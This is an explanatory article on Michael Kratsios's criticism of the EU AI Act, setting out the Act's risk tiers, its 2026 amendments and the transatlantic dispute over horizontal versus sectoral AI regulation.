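# Michael Kratsios's criticism of the EU AI Act and European AI regulation

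## Kratsios, the EU AI Act and two ways to regulate AI

Michael Kratsios directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). Under both Trump presidencies he has criticised European plans to regulate artificial intelligence. Those plans became law in 2024 as the AI Act, a European Union regulation that sets duties according to risk and applies to anyone supplying the EU market. The dispute is over how strict the rules for AI should be and whether they should be written by a legislature, in one law for every industry, or by the separate regulators that already oversee medicines, banks and aircraft.

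### Kratsios's posts and powers

Kratsios worked in finance before he joined the government. After taking a degree in political science at Princeton in 2008, he worked for the investor Peter Thiel, first as chief financial officer of Thiel's fund Clarium Capital and later as Thiel's chief of staff. He became deputy chief technology officer of the United States in March 2017, under President Trump. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) had no confirmed director for the first two years of the administration, and for part of that time Kratsios, its only political appointee, led the office in practice. The Senate confirmed him as chief technology officer by unanimous consent on 1 August 2019. He led the American AI Initiative, the administration's AI programme, and was still chief technology officer when the European Commission, the EU's executive, published its first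 plans for AI rules in February 2020. From July 2020 until Trump left office in January 2021, he was also acting under secretary of defense for research and engineering.

Between the two terms, in March 2021, he joined Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers. He became its managing director and head of strategy two months later. Trump chose him to direct OSTP in December 2024. Some experts objected to his inexperience (he was the first nominee for the post without a doctorate), but the Senate confirmed him 74 to 25 on 25 March 2025. He is also the president's science adviser.

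These posts carry influence but very little legal power. Congress set up OSTP in 1976 to advise the president, lead work on science policy and budgets across government agencies, and deal with industry, the states and other countries. It has about 150 staff and does not license products, inspect companies or fine anyone. If Kratsios wants lighter regulation of AI in medical devices, he has to persuade the president or the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates those devices. He has no authority over European law and can only argue, negotiate and help decide which agreements the United States will sign.

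### Two ways to regulate, and a question of timing

Horizontal regulation means one set of rules for a technology across all industries. Under the AI Act, a company selling software that ranks job applicants must meet the same requirements as one selling software that scores borrowers. Sectoral regulation means each industry's existing regulator makes the rules for that industry. The FDA, for example, evaluates the AI in a heart monitor as part of a medical device but has no authority over hiring software.

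A horizontal law can duplicate an industry's existing rules or fit that industry badly. Sectoral regulation can leave gaps, most obviously for a model that is used in hundreds of different products and belongs to no single industry. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview justifies the law by pointing to such a gap. It says that often nobody can find out why an AI system reached a decision, which makes it hard to tell whether the system treated a job applicant unfairly, and that existing legislation gives only some protection.

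Governments also have to choose when to intervene. They can set rules in advance, such as requiring the maker of exam-scoring software to assess its risks before any school uses it. Or they can rely on liability after harm, where patients injured by a faulty device can sue the manufacturer and the fear of such lawsuits gives manufacturers a reason to be careful. This choice is independent of whether regulation is sectoral, though people often confuse the two. The FDA, for example, is a sectoral regulator, and it reviews many devices before they go on sale. We therefore can't infer how strict somebody wants the rules to be from a preference for sectoral regulation by itself.

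The precautionary principle is the view that a plausible serious harm can justify restrictions before anyone has proved the harm. A food authority follows it when it keeps a new additive off the market because early animal studies suggest the additive causes cancer, though nobody has shown that it does so in people. The law firm Bird & Bird's *European Union Artificial Intelligence Act Guide* calls the EU's framework "comprehensive and precautionary". The word "precautionary" fits some parts of the Act much better than others.

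### How the AI Act works

The Act mostly regulates uses of AI, which it sorts into four levels of risk. It bans the nine practices at the highest level. These include social scoring, scraping the internet or CCTV footage to build facial recognition databases, and inferring the emotions of employees or students (except for medical or safety purposes). The police may not use real-time facial recognition in public places, with limited exceptions. The ninth ban, new in 2026, covers AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

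The next level, high risk, involves most of the paperwork. It covers AI systems in uses that the Act lists as dangerous to health, safety or rights, and these systems must meet set requirements before sale. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses in eight areas, including education, employment and law enforcement. Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025) gives the analysis of CVs, the evaluation of school exams and the assessment of loan applications as examples. The high-risk class also includes AI covered by Annex I, which serves as a safety component in a product with its own safety rules, such as a surgical robot. A system in an area listed in Annex III is exempt if it poses no significant risk, but its provider must document that judgement and register the system.

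The company with the software for ranking job applicants must, according to the European Commission's answers to common questions, have a risk management system, control the quality of its data, record logs, provide for human oversight, enter the product in an EU database and supply instructions to the employers who use it. It also needs technical documentation and a quality management system. These requirements are a real burden for a small firm, but they are not quite a licensing regime, because for most of the Annex III uses the company assesses its own compliance. Biometric systems are the only ones on that list that may need an outside assessor, according to the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026.

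Below the high-risk tier, the Act imposes only transparency duties. Chatbot providers must make sure people know they are talking to a machine. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must make the output detectable as artificial, and those who publish deepfakes must disclose that the content is artificial. All other systems have no obligations under the Act. While preparing its proposal, the Commission expected these to make up 85% of AI systems. That forecast weighs against critics' descriptions of the law as a blanket restriction, but it predates 2021 and the boom in chatbots, and it counts systems without regard to their importance.

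The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as large language models. These models can do many tasks and go into many products, so their developers cannot know every use in advance, and rules based on use do not fit them well. Providers must keep technical documentation and give information to the companies that build on their models; EU-OSHA (2024), the EU's agency for safety at work, lists the annexes with the details. Providers must also publish a summary of the training content and comply with EU copyright law, as the AI Governance Handbook's *EU AI Act* sets out.

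The Act places further duties on providers of the most advanced models, those with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model is capable enough to fall into this category once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic). The Commission can change that threshold, and it can also designate models on other grounds, including how autonomously they act and what tools they can use. Providers must notify the Commission when they know they are developing such a model, and must assess and reduce its systemic risks. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* states that most of the relevant providers have signed the code of practice, a voluntary and disputed document that companies can follow to show that they meet these duties.

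The Act's maximum fines depend on the offence. For a banned practice, *Chapter XII* allows up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum is €15 million or 3% for most other breaches, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving the authorities false or incomplete information, according to Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024). Small and medium-sized firms face the lower of the two amounts in each case. Providers of general-purpose models answer directly to the Commission, which can fine them up to 3% or €15 million, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* summary. The percentages matter most to very large companies. One with a worldwide turnover of €100 billion, including revenue from outside Europe, could in theory owe €7 billion for a banned practice.

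The AI Act matters to an American official such as Kratsios because it also applies to companies based outside the EU. The scope clause, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*, covers any provider that places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. It also covers foreign providers and users of a system whose output is used in the EU. Bird & Bird add that foreign suppliers must appoint a representative in the EU, and that the Act exempts systems for military, defence or national security purposes.

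### From the white paper to the Digital Omnibus

The Commission set out its first ideas in a white paper in February 2020 and proposed the law in April 2021. Practice Source's *The AI Act has been published in the EU Official Journal* (2024) dates the start of three years of debate to that month. European Sources Online records the later steps. The member states' governments, meeting in the Council, agreed their position in December 2022, the European Parliament agreed its own in June 2023, and negotiators for the two reached a deal that December. Both institutions approved the text in the spring of 2024. It appeared in the Official Journal on 12 July and entered into force on 1 August 2024. The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha writes that most regulators elsewhere were issuing ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations at that time, whereas the EU chose binding rules (*Introductory Note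 to Regulation 2024/1689*).

The Act's duties phase in over several years after its entry into force, and in 2026 the EU changed the schedule. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify EU digital law. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that the AI part of the package became law as Regulation 2026/1744 and took effect on 27 July 2026. The first of the high-risk rules would have started to apply six days later.

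Published accounts disagree about when the high-risk rules begin, mainly because they were written at different stages of the legislation. White & Case's *Long awaited EU AI Act becomes law* (2024) said most provisions would be enforced from 2 August 2026, which was correct under the original text. Under the Commission's 2025 proposal, the high-risk rules would have begun some time after the Commission confirmed that technical standards were ready, with a maximum delay of 16 months for the Annex III uses and 12 months for products. Parliament and Council dropped that condition and turned the two maximums into fixed dates. The table follows the Official Journal text and the Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, which agree.

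| Duty | Original start | Start after the Omnibus | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First eight bans | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged | Applies |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged | Applies; enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
| Transparency | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged, except for the marking of output by generative systems already on the market: 2 December 2026 | Applies |
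| Ban on non-consensual sexual images and child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 | Applies |
| High-risk uses (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | Postponed |
| High-risk AI in regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | Postponed |

So the Act's most demanding requirements for ordinary businesses do not yet apply. Once they do, high-risk systems already on the market will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers and users of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Providers of general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

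The European Union gave its reasons in the recitals of the amending regulation. The technical standards were late, as were many of the national authorities and assessment bodies, and these delays had made the burden of compliance "heavier than expected". This is a significant admission by the legislators, although it concerns how the EU had prepared for the law. The EU also insists in the recitals that the level of protection has not changed.

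Several other changes reduce companies' obligations. The original Act required companies to ensure that their staff had a sufficient understanding of AI, but now they need only take measures to support that understanding. Simplified documentation, previously reserved for small firms, is now also available to "small mid-caps", which are slightly too large to count as small. The Commission had estimated that its proposals for small mid-caps would benefit 8,250 more companies. A narrower definition of "safety component" keeps features that serve only convenience or efficiency out of the high-risk class, as long as their failure would not endanger anyone.

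The Omnibus also made parts of the law tougher. It added the ninth ban and gave the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, sole charge of most systems that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. The office can enter business premises and examine records when overseeing these systems, and it can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on companies that don't cooperate. Large American developers are likely to notice these powers more than the relief for smaller firms.

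The Act had always mixed horizontal and sectoral regulation, and the Omnibus mixed them further. For some products, including those in civil aviation, the Act has always worked mainly through the industry's own legislation, to which the EU is to add corresponding AI requirements. In July 2026 the legislators moved machinery into this group, describing the change as a move to a "sectoral approach". The Commission must now add equivalent requirements to the machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. For medical devices and other products that stay directly under the Act, it has until 2 August 2027 to specify where an industry's existing rules protect people equally well, so that the matching AI Act duties can be reduced.

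## The 2020 warnings to Europe

Kratsios spoke to a European audience on 7 November 2019 at Web Summit, a technology conference in Lisbon. These were his first major international remarks, according to The Hill's *Trump tech chief criticizes Chinese surveillance in first major international remarks*, and they were mostly about China. He said the Chinese government had "built an advanced authoritarian state by twisting technology" and that America could not resist it without Europe and its other allies (MeriTalk, 2019).

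Kratsios wanted governments to be stricter with Chinese technology companies. He accused the equipment maker Huawei of espionage and complained that countries were still considering Chinese companies for critical infrastructure such as 5G mobile networks. The EU had declined to ban Huawei entirely. But he recommended restraint on AI, saying that a country did not need "preemptive, overly-burdensome, and innovation-killing regulations" to stay true to its values. While in Lisbon, he met Margrethe Vestager, the Danish commissioner who was about to take charge of the EU's digital policy.

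### The January principles

Two months later, in January 2020, the White House had a model to offer. Trump had ordered the Office of Management and Budget, which reviews federal regulations, to work with OSTP on guidance for agencies that might regulate AI, and the office's acting director, Russell Vought, issued a draft. *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Vought, 2020) gave the agencies ten principles. Six would have been uncontroversial in Brussels: public trust, public participation, sound science, fairness, transparency, and safety and security. Vought used the other four mainly to argue for regulatory restraint: risk assessment, weighing benefits against costs, flexibility, and coordination between agencies.

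He told agencies that they did not have to reduce every foreseeable risk. They should compare an AI system with whatever it replaces, such as a driverless car's crashes with those of human drivers. He also warned them against precaution that sets an "impossibly high standard" for AI and so deprives the public of what it can offer. Vought wanted a "tiered approach", in which agencies would regulate according to the degree of risk and the lowest tier could be no regulation. Agencies could also choose pilot programmes, guidance or voluntary industry standards. The office issued the final version on 17 November 2020, according to CSIS's *What's Ahead for a Cooperative Regulatory Agenda on Artificial Intelligence?*, about two months before Trump left office.

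Kratsios described the principles' goals as public engagement, a "light-touch" approach and trustworthy AI, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2020). He spoke about them at CES, the consumer technology show in Las Vegas, where he also gave WIRED an interview, for which he thanked the magazine in a post reproduced in NTD's *White House Proposes Regulatory Principles to Govern AI Use*. In a Bloomberg op-ed of 7 January, he called having to decide between AI and our moral compass "a false choice", according to the extract published as the White House's *AI That Reflects American Values* (2020). He also wrote that Europe "should adopt similar regulatory principles", as quoted in TechHQ's *US unveils ‘light touch’ approach to AI regulation*.

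The harshest phrase of that week came from an OSTP statement that press reports did not attribute to Kratsios by name. The office told Europe and other allies to "avoid heavy handed innovation-killing models", VentureBeat reported. But Kratsios had used "innovation-killing" himself in Lisbon, and on a call with reporters he criticised "preemptive and burdensome regulation". All of these warnings came before the Commission had published its plans.

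### From heavy rules to Chinese influence

Kratsios openly argued that heavy rules, imposed early, stifle a young industry. He also said that if America and its allies are no longer the "global hubs of innovation", authoritarian governments will shape the technology, including governments that already use AI to track and imprison their own people. He mostly implied the link between these two claims, which is that innovation moves to places with lighter rules.

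The first step of Kratsios's argument is plausible, since a start-up has to pay for compliance before it has much revenue. But he offered no figures for the effect. Rademacher, a sympathetic writer, pointed to the "historic compliance costs" of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, in *Kratsios Highlights Differences Between U.S. and E.U. Approaches to A.I*. High costs are evidence of a burden, but not of how many products companies abandoned because of it.

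The Commission thought clear rules could help businesses because, without them, companies would not know what the law required of their AI products, and each member state might pass a different law. Vought reasoned similarly about the United States when he suggested that agencies might act against inconsistent state laws that prevent a national market.

The claim that lost innovation would increase Chinese influence is weaker. If a Berlin start-up moves to California to escape European rules, Europe loses a company, but democracies as a group lose nothing. China gains only if the rules reduce the democracies' total innovation, for instance because founders give up, or if Chinese companies take over the European market. The second seems unlikely under the rules the Commission later proposed, because a Chinese company selling in Berlin would have to follow them too.

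The remedy Kratsios offered also did not match the danger he described. His examples of Chinese abuse were about a state watching its citizens, but Vought's principles did not cover the American government's own use of AI. On the day the administration introduced them, an official told reporters that local bans on facial recognition were overregulation because civil servants might break the law by unlocking their government-issued phones. Kratsios was right that a country with strong AI companies has more influence over how the technology develops, but having those companies does not by itself stop a government or its police from using their products for surveillance.

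### The white paper and the two buckets

In its white paper of 19 February 2020, the European Commission proposed new mandatory requirements only for high-risk applications. An application would normally have to meet two conditions to count as high-risk. It had to be in a sector where significant risks were likely, such as healthcare, transport or energy, and the law would list all such sectors. It also had to be used in a way that made significant risks likely. The Commission gave the example of software for scheduling hospital appointments, which met only the first condition because a fault in it would not normally justify new legislation.

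Some uses would count as high-risk in any sector, including recruitment and the remote identification of people by their faces or other biometric data. Providers of high-risk systems would face requirements much like those in the final Act, with extra ones for remote biometric identification. Providers of other systems could volunteer to meet similar requirements and earn a quality label.

Kratsios responded the next day in *America's Global Tech Leadership* (2020), a public conversation at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank. He said the Commission "clumsily attempts to bucket AI-powered technologies" as high-risk or not high-risk, according to Nextgov's *White House Tech Chief Calls Europe's AI Principles Clumsy Compared to U.S.* He called this an "all-or-nothing approach" and wanted a spectrum, with sector-specific rules based on risk and use. Some kinds of AI "will require heavy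 regulatory scrutiny", he conceded, and the United States was prepared to provide it, but many others needed little or none.

Kratsios's description of the white paper was partly right. The new duties did have a single threshold, and a system just below it would escape all of them. But he was wrong to sum up the rules below that threshold as "you don't have to do anything". The Commission wrote that an application outside the high-risk class "remains entirely subject to already existing EU-rules", which include laws on product safety, discrimination and privacy. High-risk applications would not all be treated identically either, since the type and degree of human oversight would depend on the use. Gibson Dunn (2020) read the white paper as favouring requirements specific to the sector and application over blanket ones, which is close to what Kratsios said he wanted.

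In a written statement on the white paper, Kratsios again asked the EU to avoid "one-size-fits-all policies" and follow America's lead, as quoted in Fox Business' *EU eyes AI regulation. Here's what it could mean*. At Hudson he also complained of the "balkanization" of regulatory frameworks, which in his view gave China an opening. That is a reason for Europe and America to have matching rules, but those rules could be light or strict.

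### One medical diagnostic under both schemes

Kratsios said at Hudson that AI-powered medical diagnostics need different rules from drones or driverless cars. An example of such a diagnostic tool is software that marks likely tumours on lung scans for a radiologist to check.

The software meets the white paper's first condition because it is used in healthcare, and the second because a missed tumour can kill a patient, so it is high-risk. Covington's *European Commission's Plans for AI and Data* (2020) applies the same two conditions to digital health products. The company has to train the software on sufficiently broad and representative data, keep records of that data, state how accurate the software is and make sure that a human can oversee it. Before sale, the software must pass a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets its legal requirements. If it continues to learn in use,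 assessors may have to repeat the check.

In America, the FDA would regulate the software as a medical device. Following Vought's principles, it would first ask whether its existing rules were enough. It would compare the software's mistakes with those of radiologists working alone, including whether they differ in kind. It would also count the harm to patients who go without the tool during its review. It would decide how much evidence to require only after these steps, and it could require a great deal for software that can miss a cancer.

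In practice the two routes are quite similar. The Commission wanted to use existing assessment procedures for products such as medical devices, and it said that medical-device law would continue to apply. Vought called targeted conformity assessment schemes "essential". Under either approach, the company could have to satisfy a specialist assessor before a hospital bought the software. The routes differ in who sets the minimum requirements. In Europe, legislators would set them for all high-risk AI, and a health regulator could not drop one that suited lung scans badly. The FDA would have more freedom to require less, or something else.

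The gap is much wider for software that ranks job applicants, which the Commission would always have treated as high-risk. The United States has no agency like the FDA to examine hiring software before employers buy it, and Vought allowed agencies to add no new rules. American discrimination law still applied, and some states had begun to act. Illinois, for example, required businesses to share details about their use of AI in online job interviews. The dispute over hiring software was about whether anyone checks the product in advance, while in medicine, which already had a strong regulator, it was mostly about who writes the rules. Kratsios's medical example therefore made the sectoral model look better than it would have looked in other fields.

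### The replies

Two people from the technology industry responded to Kratsios in the same Nextgov article, and neither agreed with him. Aaron Cooper, vice president of global policy at BSA, a trade association for software companies, thought it was too early to know whether Europe and America would diverge, because the white paper was a basis for discussion and not yet a regulatory framework. He said the Commission's two categories "aren't unusual buckets" and that the FDA also has special procedures for software in medical devices because of the risks. Cooper's view carries some weight because BSA's members would have to comply with European rules and had reason to object to bad ones.

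Agustin Huerta, a vice president at the software company Globant, criticised the American side more directly. He saw "too much focus on leading the industry" and too little on protecting citizens from bias and unethical uses of AI. He also argued that AI regulation depends on data regulation, where the EU had the GDPR and the United States had little outside health data. Kratsios left this difference out of his comparison. An American regulator applying light AI rules would have fewer privacy rules to rely on than a European one.

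European officials do not seem to have answered Kratsios by name. The European Commission had stated its general position on the day of the white paper, announcing in *Shaping Europe's digital future* that Europe would pursue "its own path" while working closely with its international partners. Later that year Vestager responded to the complaint that Europe was too bureaucratic about digital technology. She said the EU's objectives were "more relevant than ever" because AI could work miracles but could also discriminate and amplify existing prejudices, according to the Hungarian government's *AI rules needed more than ever, says top EU official*.

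### From two buckets to several levels

Vestager came close to agreeing with the critics about the risk categories. The Commission had received about 1,200 submissions in its consultation on the white paper. In June 2020 she said that most contributors supported a focus on high-risk applications, but few believed that the Commission had "already found the silver bullet" for telling high risk from low (MLex, 2020). Stanford's institute for human-centred AI was among those who asked for a spectrum of risk (Stanford HAI, 2020). Kratsios's objection was therefore fairly common, and people friendlier to regulation shared it.

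Other critics thought the white paper too weak. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch complained in *EU Commission publishes white paper on AI regulation 20 days before schedule* that the Commission had dropped the idea of a moratorium on real-time face recognition, which it had discussed in an earlier draft. It also found the risk test circular. That criticism has some force, because an application was high-risk if its use was likely to create significant risks, and so the result depended largely on who decided which risks were significant.

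In October 2020 Vestager confirmed that the Commission intended to stop requiring both conditions and judge an application by its use alone, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, Commission is abandoning idea of cumulative criteria to identify high-risk* (2020). Kratsios had asked for rules that were both use-based and sector-specific. The change met the first demand but went against the second, because it dropped the condition about sectors.

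The final Act has four levels of risk and separate rules for general-purpose models, so the charge of two buckets, which Kratsios would repeat in his second post, does not describe it accurately. A narrower version of the charge holds, because most of the duties on permitted uses fall on the high-risk class. A company whose product falls just inside that class has far more to do than one whose product falls just outside, even if the products are almost equally dangerous. The exemption for listed uses that pose no significant risk reduces this disparity. Kratsios's spectrum would avoid the sudden jump, but companies would be less sure in advance which rules they will face.

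## The attack on the AI Act in 2025 and early 2026

Vice President JD Vance made the administration's case against European regulation at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025, while Kratsios was awaiting Senate confirmation. France and India hosted the summit, which brought together governments and companies. Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety.

### Vance's speech and the first replies

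Vance made four points, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025): American AI would remain the world's standard, excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry", AI must stay free of ideological bias, and AI would create jobs. He wanted international rules that encourage AI instead of strangling it, and he asked Europeans in particular to be more optimistic.

His examples of "onerous international rules" were two older European laws. He attacked the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, for making companies police "so-called misinformation". He said the GDPR left small firms with "endless legal compliance costs" and that some had blocked European users to avoid it. He also warned that America would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies.

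At the same summit, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, defended the AI Act as a single set of rules in place of 27 national ones, but she also promised to cut red tape. Adamson and Madhani (2025) put her promise after Vance's words in the headline of *JD Vance says AI is ‘on par with the invention of the steam engine’*, where it is easy to mistake for his. French President Emmanuel Macron had said the evening before that Europe must simplify its rules and "resynchronize" with the rest of the world.

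Fortune (2025) reported in March that Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the Act, thought it "very naive" to expect concessions to satisfy the Trump administration "because it would never be enough".

Most of what Vance said about regulation repeated arguments from Kratsios's first term. Kratsios had been warning Europe about "innovation-killing" rules since 2019, and Vance's objection to an "overly precautionary regulatory regime" resembled the White House guidance of 2020. The complaint about censorship and the threat were new. In 2020 Kratsios had mainly argued that Europe would hurt itself and help China. Vance also complained that European rules hurt American companies, and by the summer Kratsios was making that complaint too.

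### The charges at CSIS

Trump had ordered Kratsios and two other advisers to write an AI Action Plan. On 30 July 2025, a week after its publication, Kratsios discussed the plan at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Gregory Allen, a CSIS researcher who had worked with him in government, asked about the AI Act, and Kratsios called the Act "particularly disappointing".

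Kratsios criticized the EU on four points, according to the CSIS transcript *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios* (2025). He said the EU had begun work on the Act before large language models became "what they are today", and that it still used "antiquated" categories of high and low risk, an objection he had also made in 2020. He also objected that the EU regulated AI as a single thing across all industries, which Allen compared to having "computer rules". He said the EU was pressing American companies to sign a code of practice because it could not implement the Act.

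Kratsios was right about the Act's origins. Euronews (2024) reported that the Commission's 2021 proposal had no provisions for foundation models, an earlier name for general-purpose models, but legislators added them before the Act became law. In December 2022, the member states agreed on a position that would have extended some high-risk requirements to general-purpose AI, according to JD Supra. ChatGPT had launched only days earlier, on 30 November, so the idea did not start with the chatbot's success.

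The European Parliament went further in June 2023. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) describes its text as the first to take full account of the new models. Germany, France and Italy resisted and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". The negotiators settled the matter that December after a 36-hour session. The legislators had therefore seen the weakness that Kratsios described and tried to fix it more than a year before he spoke.

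He could have made a better case with another argument he used that morning, against President Biden's 2023 order on AI. He mocked the order's reporting threshold of 10^26 operations of training compute as a number "pulled out of thin air" that 33 models had already passed. The AI Act's threshold for systemic risk is ten times lower, so the same objection applies to it with more force. His count probably refers to the European threshold, since Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training runs, had found just over 30 models above 10^25 by mid-2025. A fixed threshold becomes outdated quickly when developers keep using more compute. The Commission can raise it, but until then the strictest duties may apply to models that are no longer near the frontier.

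The third charge, that the Act is horizontal, is mostly accurate. Whether this is a fault depends on the alternative. Kratsios told CSIS that American start-ups could not cope with one AI law in California and another in Colorado, and that any rules should be "uniform across the country". In January 2026 he urged Congress to adopt a federal standard (McKenzie, 2026, *Kratsios Calls on Congress to Back Federal AI Strategy*). The EU has the same worry about differing laws in its 27 member states. It would therefore be inconsistent for Kratsios to treat a single rulebook for a large market as a burden in itself, though he can still want national rules to be sectoral.

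### The dispute over the code of practice

At CSIS, Kratsios was harshest about the code. He said the EU had American companies "over the barrel of a gun" because those that didn't sign would face the AI Act, which he called "much more stringent". He also thought the EU had turned to the code because of its "inability to actually implement the act".

The history doesn't support him, because the legislators had planned the code from the start. The Act, adopted in 2024, requires the AI Office to encourage codes of practice and sets a deadline of 2 May 2025 for them, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 56* shows. If no adequate code was ready by 2 August, the Commission could impose common rules instead. The code appeared on 10 July, about ten weeks late, so Kratsios could fairly complain that companies had only three weeks to study it before the duties began.

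He also misdescribed the choice of whether to sign. A company that signs is still bound by the Act, as Kroet (2025) reported when the first signatures came in, but it can point to the code to show that it complies. The European Commission then concentrates on checking whether the company follows the code. Signatories can withdraw at any time. A company that doesn't sign must report its own measures and explain why they are sufficient, for instance by comparing them with the code's. It may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

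Companies also have a financial incentive to sign the code. When the Commission sets a fine, it must take into account any commitments the company made under a code, according to the text of Article 101 on the European Commission's website. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, wrote that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The code is voluntary, but Kratsios could fairly have called these incentives "pressure". The gun in his image is the Act itself, which applies to companies whether or not they sign.

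About 26 companies signed in time for the first list, which the Commission published two days after Kratsios spoke. The table is based on the list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

| Position | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed the full code | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI; Europe's Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha; others |
| Signed only the safety and security chapter | xAI |
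| Not on the list | Meta; China's Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek |

Some companies signed the code of practice reluctantly. Google's Kent Walker warned that it risked "slowing down Europe's development and deployment of AI", according to Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025). Meta's Joel Kaplan had already called it "unworkable and infeasible" in February, as Bloomberg Government's *Vance Warns Europe Against Over-Regulation of Emerging AI* reported, and Meta refused to sign in July. Meta kept offering its AI products in Europe, which is good evidence that a large American company could refuse, though a small one might find the extra questions from Brussels harder to handle.

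The American government had objected before Kratsios did. In the spring of 2025 the US Mission to the EU sent a letter in which it called the draft code too onerous and asked the EU to pause the Act until it had dealt with Washington's concerns, according to PYMNTS. In early July the heads of leading European companies also sought a delay, asking for a two-year "clock-stop", Chatham House reported. The EU later postponed the high-risk rules but did not change the start date for the rules on general-purpose models.

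### A model that belongs to no sector

At CSIS, Kratsios again offered sectoral regulation as the alternative, citing the FDA's regulation of medical diagnostics as an example. He added that the road safety agency had learned to deal with electronics in cars and could learn to deal with AI. He said regulators understand the technology well enough to keep pace and "will over time get better at it".

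Regulating AI by industry works for a finished product with an obvious regulator, but it is harder to apply to the language model inside the product. Suppose a hospital supplier builds a developer's model into diagnostic software, a bank uses the same model to answer customers, and a student uses it to write essays. The FDA can question the supplier and the bank's regulator can question the bank, but neither oversees the developer. If the model would also help somebody make a biological weapon, that danger isn't specific to any industry. The AI Act addresses this by putting duties directly on the developer.

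When Allen asked about chemical, biological and nuclear risks, Kratsios said the federal government had a "very important responsibility" to evaluate them and that its national laboratories had the experts to do it. He also wanted the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which the Biden administration had founded as the AI Safety Institute, to work out how to measure what models can do. This is close to a horizontal approach, because one group of specialists would study a model's dangers across all its uses instead of leaving them to sectoral regulators. He did not propose any duty on developers to cooperate or to act on the results.

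State law could supply such duties. California passed a law on the most advanced models in September 2025. A year later, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told Axios (2026) that American safeguards were emerging through state laws and court cases. But Kratsios wants Congress to override state AI laws. Unless a federal law replaced them, overriding them would widen the gap his sectoral model leaves.

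### Answers from Brussels

Virkkunen toured the United States in May 2025. Her announced meetings in Washington included Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, and Brendan Carr, the head of the federal communications regulator, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles. She said during the tour that European rules "are the same for European companies, Asian companies, and US companies" and so were not trade barriers, according to Energy Daily. That answers a charge of discrimination on paper, but American companies could still bear most of the costs because most of the leading models are American.

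MLex covered Kratsios's CSIS remarks the next day. *Forcing AI companies to sign EU AI code is 'unfortunate'* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that a former EU policymaker "strongly rebutted" his view that the Act was proving inadequate. Lucilla Sioli, the director of the EU's AI Office, gave the fullest reply at CSIS four weeks later. She did not mention Kratsios, but her interviewer asked about the American view of Europe as a continent of "fear and overregulation".

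Sioli denied that there was a trade-off between regulation and innovation, arguing that people will not use a technology they don't trust (CSIS's *Inside Europe’s AI Strategy with EU AI Office Director Lucilla Sioli* (2025)). She pointed out that the Act exempts research and development and said that it leaves about 90% of the AI market unregulated. She also cited 76 expressions of interest in building "gigafactories", very large computing centres for AI, as evidence that companies still wanted to invest. This is weak evidence, because expressions of interest are not binding and the public sector would pay part of the cost.

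Kratsios met European ministers in Montréal in December, when he opened a meeting of the G7, which the EU also attends. He was more conciliatory there than at CSIS. He asked for "smart, sector-specific regulations tailored to each nation's priorities", but also said that the benefits of AI "will not be fully realized by complete de-regulation", according to Fox News. He also agreed that rules can earn public trust and so speed up adoption, which is Sioli's main argument for the AI Act.

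### The "A-B test"

In January 2026, Kratsios told a House subcommittee that "one-size-fits-all regulation" was the wrong way to handle AI, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. In an NBC News interview that month, before the World Economic Forum in Davos, he called the AI Act an "absolute disaster" and said that decades of technology policy amounted to an "A-B test".

In an A-B test, a company shows two versions of a web page to randomly chosen groups of users and keeps the one that does better. By the same logic, if Europe regulated technology heavily, America regulated it lightly, and America ended up with the giant companies, then light regulation won. The argument is appealing because the difference in results is so large. Vance reasoned similarly in Paris when he credited America's "open regulatory environment" for its lead in AI investment.

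But the two continents differ in many ways besides regulation, so comparing them does not isolate its effect. The AI Act cannot explain much of the American lead. At the time of the interview, its bans had applied for less than a year and its duties for general-purpose models for about five months, while its high-risk rules did not yet apply. Some founders may have left Europe in anticipation of the law, but the biggest American technology companies had grown large long before the Commission proposed it.

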